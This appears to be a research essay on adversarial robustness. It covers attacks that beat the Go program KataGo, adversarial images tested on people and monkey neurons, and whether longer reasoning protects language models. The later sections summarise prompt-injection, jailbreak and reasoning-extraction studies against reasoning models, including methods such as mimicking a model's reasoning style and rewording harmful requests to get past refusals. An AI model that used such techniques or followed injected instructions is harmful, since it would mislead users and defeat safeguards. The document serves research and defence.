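The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the same strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more programs with the strategy.

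Pelrine could give the bot a head start and still win, but in ordinary play even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a head start to beat KataGo. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin won by two games to one in July 2026. He started two stones ahead, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The two results are not directly comparable because Shin's opponent was a KataGo several years newer than the bot Pelrine beat.

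### What KataGo misjudges

The cyclic adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a large ring, which the adversary gradually encloses from outside. If the adversary fills every empty point next to the ring, it captures the whole ring and usually wins.

An amateur would see the danger and know how to save the ring. The small group inside it has few empty points left around it, so KataGo could capture that group first and open up space for the ring. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before it loses the ring.

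Search helps less than it should because both terms in the formula come from the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the average $\bar{V}$ stays high until the search reaches positions close to the capture. If the network also gives the saving move a hundredth of the probability it should, the search needs 10,000 times as many visits to give that move the same bonus, because the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$.

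Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing two positions that were identical except for one stone that completed the ring. The network's internal values were fairly similar up to its 25th layer, but a few groups of values differed sharply in the 26th. Later training on ring positions changed those same groups. This suggests a fairly specific fault but doesn't explain how it arose.

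### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to fix the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions, and that share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

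In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences by training new attackers against each defended program. The table gives each attacker's training compute as a share of the defended program's, and its win rate at three levels of search. The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

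| Defended program and attacker | Attacker's computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, "gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo of December 2023, ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
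| Transformer network, ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The first defence, Wu's repair, was to train KataGo on attack positions. The May 2024 version had trained on more of them than the December 2023 version, including some from the two attackers that had beaten the December version, but a new attacker still won most games against it. Training that attacker from an existing one took about 290 more days of computing on a single GPU, compared with about 41,500 for all of KataGo's training.

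For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds it could beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, which had never seen the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training made some attacks much harder. The defended KataGo was also weaker than the undefended one, which won 66% of the games between them when both used 4,096 visits.

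The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top human professionals, but a ring attack won 78% of games against it.

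Training this attack took more than four times as much computation as training the program it beat. Most of that went into the original adversary, and the further training took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 for the program. The better evidence against Wu's suggestion is that the original adversary won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without any training against a transformer, and that a human expert could carry out the new attack by hand.

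A different network design may still reduce the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On positions from 24 games of the original adversary, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. Both networks learned from human games, and the test used an existing attack, so the 24% doesn't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

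### KataGo since 2024

The main KataGo project has now moved to transformers as well. On its training site, the project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks, and self-play began to switch to them in late August 2026. The site's update log lists no test against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason to expect that the new networks are still vulnerable, but they are much stronger than the transformer in that experiment, and Wu's training positions may have helped them resist the attacks.

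KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe an optional feature from October 2025 that helps people who use KataGo to analyse games. If someone follows a line of play far enough for KataGo to find a move it had missed, it can use that discovery when it returns to earlier positions. This could help with rings, but only after someone has explored the right line.

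In August 2026 Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said that people could beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). The article doesn't identify a program version or any games, so it is weak evidence about the latest networks.

### A gap in skill or a limit of average strength

In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the three defences, Wu gives an explanation that supports the view that vulnerability comes from incomplete skill. On this reading, KataGo is a superb player that never properly learned one part of the game. Go contains an enormous variety of fights between large groups, and self-play explores the normal ones reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from normal fights doesn't carry over to them. A ring may be large or small, and the group inside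 it may be safe, doomed or undecided, so there are many flaws to find. Each attacker finds one or two and gains nothing by finding others.

The "gift" attack fits the same explanation, though it doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters, and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so the network had probably generalised too far from those shapes.

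Nine rounds of training did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general, which suggests that its problem is more than a lack of practice with varied examples. A little training was enough to defeat every fixed attack, but most of the later attacks that worked reliably used rings again. Each new variation could defeat a program that had learned to counter the last one, even though a person would find them about equally difficult.

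Tseng and colleagues conclude that stronger average play may not make a program robust, even with simple defences added. They propose a standard called human robustness, which a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point in a game and consistently do much better. Every program they tested failed, because an amateur could step in and save the ring.

Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that stronger play doesn't steadily remove weaknesses. The strategy that beat the latest KataGo worked well against an older strong version but poorly against a very early, weak one. The weak version had other flaws, which an earlier form of the adversary exploited. KataGo therefore lost some weaknesses and gained others as it improved.

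The skill-gap reading is probably right about why KataGo loses these games. But the prediction that a system with human-level ability will be as hard to fool as a person is still wrong, because KataGo passed human level long ago and still makes mistakes that amateurs avoid. Its results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal this weakness. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before they trained an adversary to look for them.

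### What Go cannot show about general systems

Go favours the defender in some ways, but self-play may be an unusually poor preparation for strange opponents. KataGo trains mostly by playing against itself, while a language model learns from text by millions of different people. All the programs that lost to ring attacks were trained in broadly similar ways. Tseng and colleagues point to methods that train against a population of opponents, or that approximate an unexploitable strategy, as one program did for the board game Stratego. Programs trained with such methods might discover ring attacks during training without help, so the Go results do not show that every kind of training leaves weaknesses like these.

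KataGo's improvement over time also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because its developers changed the network design and training methods too. And KataGo can't detect that an opponent is playing oddly, work out why, and change its approach during the game, as a more general system might.

The attackers also had the advantage of training the cyclic adversary on about a million games against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can limit such attempts, watch for them and update the model in response. But Pelrine beat programs that the adversary had never trained against, so these precautions may fail if an attacker can first develop a strategy on a similar public system.

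## Whether people can be fooled in the same way

An amateur Go player can see the danger to a ring of stones that KataGo misses, and almost anyone can name the dog in an altered photograph. Researchers often treat people as proof that a competent system can be robust. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explained that if the human brain resists adversarial examples, a mechanism for resisting them exists that engineers might copy. If adversarial examples fool the brain too, researchers may do better to design systems that stay secure even when some of their parts aren't robust.

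To test whether people can be fooled, researchers need a definition of a mistake, because people can't be wrong if the right answer is whatever they say. Elsayed and colleagues used the label people give the unaltered picture as the right answer, and assumed their changes were too small to make the picture show something else.

### Attacks made with ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues could not read a brain's parameters, so they relied on the fact that an attack on one system often works on another. They gave each of ten networks an extra first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, and then computed changes that fooled all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the common limit. Viewers could see the changes but, given enough time, could still name the object.

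In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, then random patterns that interrupted their processing of it. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers flipped the computed changes upside down before adding them to the picture. This kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all of its effect on networks.

People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, put the increase for this design at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's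 label more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain.

Viewers with no time limit generally gave the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. Longer viewing lets signals travel back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, and this feedback may correct the error. Alternatively, people may remain just as vulnerable to attack in general, but attacks computed on networks without feedback may stop working once the brain has time to use feedback.

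Other research has tested whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the label it had given. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that the network had classified with high confidence as objects such as a bagel. In a version with 48 possible labels, 88% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

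The 88% figure is easy to misread because a participant who matched the network on only two of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 74% | 50% |
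| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 62% | 50% |
| Choose among 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Guess which wrong digit the network saw in an altered digit | 16% | 11% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test, using only labels that suited the picture. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People's agreement with the network fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, although the network was more than 99% confident in its answers. People had mostly been making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an attack can change what people see.

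Veerabadran and colleagues tested that more directly, with much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2/255, the 389 participants chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. The difference from 50% is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with larger changes. A network that wasn't used to compute the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

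These attacks slightly biased people's choices but rarely caused mistakes. When participants named a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that somebody could use such small effects on very many people, perhaps to make a politician look more trustworthy. It is unknown whether this would work, because their experiments tested only which object people thought a picture resembled.

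### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Networks may simply be poor guides to what would fool a brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tried to improve the guide by recording from the brain while they attacked it. They placed electrodes in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and measured the responses at 21 sites. The experiment repeated the same steps over six days:

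1. A network predicted how each site would respond to a picture.
2. The researchers used the network to compute small changes that should raise or lower the response as much as possible.
3. The monkey saw the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each.
4. The researchers retrained the network on the measured responses, and used it to compute better attacks for the next day.

The total change to a picture (the square root of the sum of squared changes) ranged from 1 to 10, below the 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 allows. At a total change of 1, people could tell an altered picture from the original only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The effect of these smallest changes on the neurons still grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, as the network improved.

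The neurons were about ten times less sensitive than comparable units in a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The comparison also favours the brain, because the researchers attacked the artificial networks with full access to their parameters but attacked the neurons through an imperfect model. The neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than the measured value.

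In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used nearly invisible changes to pictures to control neural activity at chosen sites in macaques. In one experiment they recorded from seven sites and tried to excite one without affecting the rest. Unaltered pictures produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second at one target site, while the altered pictures produced 514 on average. The other sites' responses typically stayed close to normal. The effects were weaker and less precise than the model had predicted.

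The choice of network matters for such attacks. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that pictures made with a robust network changed a monkey's neural responses precisely, while pictures made with a standard network gave much weaker control.

Sensitive neurons don't necessarily make vision unreliable. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct errors by combining signals from many neurons, or at a later stage of processing. Alternatively, primates' object recognition may be less robust than it seems. Researchers can test this by asking people what they see.

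### Attacks made with robust networks

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to compute changes to photographs, then showed the altered photographs to 119 people, each image for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". The distance between an altered photograph and its original was at most 30, or about 20/255 per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

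With changes of this size, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes of the same size computed with a standard network had almost no effect.

The disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing times don't explain the result. The amount of change doesn't explain it either, because the budget in the 2018 experiment corresponds to a total of 48.7, and those pictures only slightly increased people's errors. Part of people's apparent robustness in the earlier experiments therefore came from using attacks that were better suited to ordinary networks than to brains.

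People were still harder to fool than the networks. The researchers tested the same pictures on a second robust network, which had the same design but was trained separately. The changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as this network.

### When an attack changes the right answer

If someone alters a photograph of a dog until people see a cat, it may have become a picture of a cat. Guo and colleagues, citing Tramèr and colleagues on excessive invariance, note that a total change above 20 is enough to paste a new object into a picture. Some of the 90% in the experiment with robust networks may therefore be correct descriptions of the altered pictures. Blending in photographs of the target category did not work with the same total change, so the alterations made using the networks were at least far more efficient at changing what people see.

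The same problem arises at the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures under attack. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked pictures, then the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures, and each person's was at least 21% lower.

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked pictures. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have been right about all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly. This gave an estimate of 90.46%, close to the ceiling of about 90% that they predict for networks, no matter how much computation is used to train them.

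Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked picture invalid if it no longer clearly shows an object that fits its label. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four observers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the network and most of the observers gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.

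A system that sees exactly as people do could not score 100% on a test that contains these invalid pictures. Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. Invalid pictures account for 727 of the network's 2,629 failures, and the other 1,902 are still mistakes by a human standard.

The estimate for people is rough. It is based on only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the study, and nobody tested people on the 7,371 pictures that they supposedly would have labelled correctly. People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. By a rough calculation, a third or more of their mistakes would have happened without any attack. The attacks also targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure human robust accuracy. An attack designed for one of the three people might have lowered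 that person's accuracy much further.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect for the classifier modelled on the eye. An audience saw two pictures that had fooled the classifier within a budget of 8/255, and consistently made the same mistakes as it did. The test used only two pictures and a short list of possible labels, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

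### Why the comparison is unequal

Nobody has attacked a person as thoroughly as researchers routinely attack a network. An attacker can use one calculation to get the gradient of a network's loss, which shows how a small change to each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture would affect that loss. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. An attacker could instead change one value at a time and ask a person what they see, but a single step of the attack would take 150,528 questions, and no single change would noticeably affect the answers.

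Attackers also get far more attempts against a network than against a person or an animal. When Guo and colleagues attacked a unit in a network, they ran 100 searches of 250 steps for each picture and kept the best result. The network therefore processed at least 25,000 versions of one picture, while the monkey saw some pictures only twice. The adversary that beat KataGo trained on about a million games. A person would need about five weeks to look at a million pictures, at one per second for eight hours a day.

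A person would also change during those five weeks, whereas researchers can restore a network to the same state before each attempt. A participant who has seen the original dog may recognise it in later versions, or learn what the attacks look like.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, measured how much a classifier's agreement with people depends on whether the pictures were designed to target it. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two adversarially trained classifiers would confidently give different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with no time limit. The four classifiers agreed with people on 49–51% of the pictures designed to target them, no better than guessing. On pictures designed to target the other classifiers, they agreed with people 65–72%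 of the time.

People agreed with one another much more, and the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. But nobody had designed a picture to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. Reznik and colleagues note that individuals may have such weaknesses, which remain hidden because they are hard to look for. The generated pictures also weren't small alterations of photographs, so the classifiers could fail on them and still be robust within a perturbation budget.

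A fairer comparison develops attacks on one network and tests them on both people and a different network. Two of the experiments above did this, and people were harder to fool in both. In one, people followed a change of 2/255 on 52% of choices, while a network followed it on 85.3%. In the other, people needed a change about twice as large as the second robust network did. Even this comparison probably favours people, because an attack is more likely to transfer between two similar networks than from a network to a brain.

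### What human vision proves

Human vision is far more robust than an undefended network against every attack tried on both. The median change needed to fool the largest CLIP model described earlier was 0.05% of the brightness range per pixel value. Changes more than a hundred times larger barely affected people's answers when those changes came from a standard network. Unequal access is unlikely to explain all of this difference. Adversarially trained networks are much more robust than standard ones against the same attacks with the same access, so the way a system learns matters too.

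But intelligence does not make people completely robust. An attacker with a suitable network can change most of their answers by altering images by much less than the difference between two photographs, although some of those alterations also change the right answer. A supporter of the unfinished-competence view can still predict that a system with human-level ability will be as robust as a person, but has to accept that such a system may still be open to attack.

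The monkey experiments weaken even that prediction. A macaque is far more generally capable than an image classifier, yet after adversarial training the classifiers' units were about as robust as the macaque's neurons, so the training produced that robustness without general intelligence. But the experiments compared single neurons and units, so they don't show that a whole macaque is as easy to fool as a whole network.

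People also fall for fraud and propaganda, which shows that words can mislead intelligent people. These cases are a weaker comparison than altered photographs, even though they may seem closer to jailbreaks, because an argument has no perturbation budget and often no agreed right answer. Someone persuaded by a good argument hasn't made a mistake. These cases also provide no figure to compare with a model's attack success rate.

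Nobody can copy a brain and practise attacks on it, which may explain much of the remaining difference in robustness between people and adversarially trained networks. If so, attacks on people should become more effective as models of the brain improve. The results so far fit this prediction. Attacks built with robust networks changed people's answers far more than those built with the ordinary networks of 2018, and Guo and colleagues' attacks improved within days.

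## Whether longer reasoning makes models robust

People who saw an altered picture for about 70 milliseconds made mistakes that they mostly avoided when they could look for longer. Developers can also give more time to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Longer reasoning raises a model's inference-time compute, the computation it uses while answering, and usually makes its answers more accurate. If longer reasoning also makes the model harder to attack, general ability can make it robust without any training against attacks.

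### OpenAI's experiments

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They requested different amounts of reasoning and did no adversarial training for the tasks in the study.

Mathematics problems gave the clearest test because it is unambiguous whether an attack has worked. Each prompt told the model to ignore any text inside a marked block, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply the right answer by seven.

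The researchers also varied the attacker's effort. One attack filled the block with more and more examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a language model made up to 25 attempts, drawing on its earlier failures. A third needed white-box access and directly adjusted the numbers that represent words inside the target model.

Attacks worked more often when the attacker put in more effort and less often when the model reasoned for longer. For any fixed number of examples in the block, the success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased. In one transcript, the model considered answering 42, then noted that the examples were inside the block and correctly multiplied 66 by 53. Longer reasoning also helped against the white-box attack on nearly all tasks, but a strong enough version of the attack still worked at every reasoning length tested.

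The results were similar when the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word. More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

These results are the strongest evidence so far that greater capability can make models more robust. More pretraining had given little protection, and adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean inputs, whereas longer reasoning also improved ordinary performance. But when the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack's success rate rose at first as the model reasoned more. Zaremba and colleagues think this happened because a model that reasoned very little could not carry out the attacker's instructions.

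### Unclear policies and other exceptions

Longer reasoning helped much less when a language model reworded harmful requests to get past o1's refusals. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear policies. An attacker can turn a request for help with wrongdoing into a general question that the policy allows, and the automatic grader may still count the answer as harmful. For example, the grader failed the model for describing how people had plagiarised academic work, though nothing in the description was illegal.

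Two other tests support this explanation. Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 requests that clearly violated OpenAI's policies, and resistance rose almost steadily with more reasoning. They also had 40 people attack o1-preview, with expert judges deciding what counted as a violation. The attackers didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced. They found 20 working prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

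| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning doubled the number of attempts human attackers needed, but they still broke the model at every level. The mathematics tasks were also much simpler than real policies, which may explain some of the difference that Zaremba and colleagues attribute to clarity. Even if they are right, attackers will look for the unclear parts of a policy, and a model can't work out what its developer meant to forbid just by reasoning longer.

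An attacker can also target the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest. The model may have got stuck in unproductive loops, or difficult inputs may have caused both the long reasoning and the failures.

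### When an attacker can reach the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users, but many open models show theirs. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open reasoning models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They forced a model to answer when it reached its budget, and added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it was about to stop early.

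Longer reasoning helped the open models, as it had helped o1, when only their final answers were judged. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It protected a secret in its prompt about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and about 80% with the largest. Refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3-8B's staying at around 70%.

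The results reversed when Wu and colleagues counted any failure in the reasoning itself. On the prompt-injection test, the robustness of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They explain this with simple probability. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

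$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With a probability of one in 10,000 per token, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Longer reasoning can improve a model's final answer by letting it correct earlier mistakes, but it can also reveal more to an attacker who sees the reasoning. A mistake that the model later corrects does little harm if the attacker only wants to change the final answer. But if the attacker wants a password or dangerous instructions, the attack succeeds once they appear in the reasoning, even if the model leaves them out of its answer.

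Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Some models use tools while they reason, and they may make a payment or delete a file that a later step can't undo. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call outside programs in their reasoning. One model in Microsoft's Phi-4 family made unsafe calls in 0% of cases with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and in about 13% with a budget of 8,000. Wu and colleagues also cite a competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

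*INFUSE* found no such link within a single model, but it counted steps in a task rather than tokens of reasoning, so its finding doesn't contradict this.

Attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that injected text written in the target model's own reasoning style succeeded up to 50% of the time, while similar standard injections never worked.

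### Why earlier training matters

Longer reasoning made o1 only slightly harder to fool with altered pictures. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts pictures on 200 photographs from Attack-Bard, with changes of up to 16/255 computed on other models. The altered photographs fooled it 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. Unclear policies can't explain these errors, since people make few errors on pictures with changes of that size.

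McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that inference-time compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. A model can't reach the right answer by reasoning if the attack has already distorted its internal representation of the image. Adversarial training should therefore make later reasoning more useful.

The table shows the accuracy of three related models on Attack-Bard, without and with written reasoning, when they had to choose from 30 labels. All three models answer questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a small amount in its image-processing component, and one had it throughout training.

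| Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Small amount | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Throughout | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning removed 41% of the errors on unaltered pictures but only 10% of those on attacked pictures for the model without adversarial training. For the model with the most adversarial training, it removed 28% of the errors on unaltered pictures and 29% of those on attacked ones. Size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training. When a 90-billion-parameter Llama model had 1,000 labels to choose from, reasoning raised its accuracy on attacked pictures only from 27.0% to 27.5%.

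The evidence that only the adversarially trained models benefit is weaker than McDonald and colleagues suggest. They counted a gain as significant only at the 1% level, and the first model's gain of 6.5 points would have passed the more common 5% test. With only 200 pictures, that gain is also hard to distinguish from the second model's 9.5 points.

A white-box attack produced a larger difference between the same models. The attacker altered pictures to make each model misname an object's shape, colour or texture, while the prompt described the object correctly and told the model to trust the description. The extra computation came from repeating the description five times. At a budget of 64/255, this raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the model with the most. A budget this large may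 also let the attacker change the right answer. The attack made the most robust model call a football a cube by adding something that looked like a cube to the picture.

Another test shows how an attack can remove the information that reasoning needs. McDonald and colleagues had each of the three models describe the attacked pictures, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label from the description alone. One picture showed an American coot, a black water bird. The model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" no matter how long it reasoned. The most robust model described a black bird. Claude chose the wrong bird after a little reasoning but the right one after more.

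McDonald and colleagues also gave the image-processing component of a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, a small amount of adversarial training. Longer reasoning then made the model considerably more robust, but did little for the original version. However, versions whose training put the most weight on attacks did well with hardly any reasoning and gained less from more of it, perhaps because training had already provided most of the possible benefit.

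In these experiments, reasoning mostly added to robustness that came from training against attacks. Longer reasoning may improve robustness on text without such training, because most attacks on language models use ordinary words, which the models have seen many times. The hypothesis therefore fits both o1's large gains on text tasks with clear rules and its small gain on altered pictures.

### Reasoning models in 2026

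Tests of newer models show smaller and less consistent gains from longer reasoning. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) used a language model trained to write prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. Single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The researchers didn't retrain the attacker for each level, so an attacker trained against high effort might remove even this small gain.

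In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared three of its models with and without extended thinking, which gives them more room to reason. The attackers adapted their prompt injections to the models. The table gives the success rate per attempt without separate safeguards, first with extended thinking off and then with it on.

| Model | Writing code | Operating a computer | Using a browser |
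|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% → 18.3% | 19.0% → 41.8% | 16.2% → 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7% → 0.3% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 20.0% → 17.8% | 0.5% → 0.3% |

Extended thinking lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine comparisons, raised it in three and made no difference in one. The differences between models were often much larger. In the browser tests, attacks succeeded over 30 times as often against Sonnet 4.5 as against Opus 4.6 without extended thinking.

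Reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen-Flash easier to attack. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate in seven of eight comparisons. In a simulated bank, for example, one kind of injection succeeded 33.3% of the time without reasoning and 66.0% with it. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected instructions but no better at detecting them. Zaremba and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the early rise in attack success against o1, but the Qwen-Flash tests showed no later fall in attack success.

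Public competitions have not yet shown whether robustness increases with reasoning effort. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers turned reasoning off for all but three models. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest attack success rate of all 13, at 8.5%, while another, Claude Haiku 4.5, had one of the lowest, at 1.3%.

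Dziemian and colleagues afterwards made the only direct comparison, testing two versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 by replaying attacks that had already succeeded. The attacks worked 30% of the time on the version that reasons and 35% on the one that doesn't. This probably understates the difference, because some of the attacks came from people trying to break the reasoning version. But the versions may also differ in training. The organisers plan to test models both with and without reasoning in the next contest.

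### Noticing, checking or spending more

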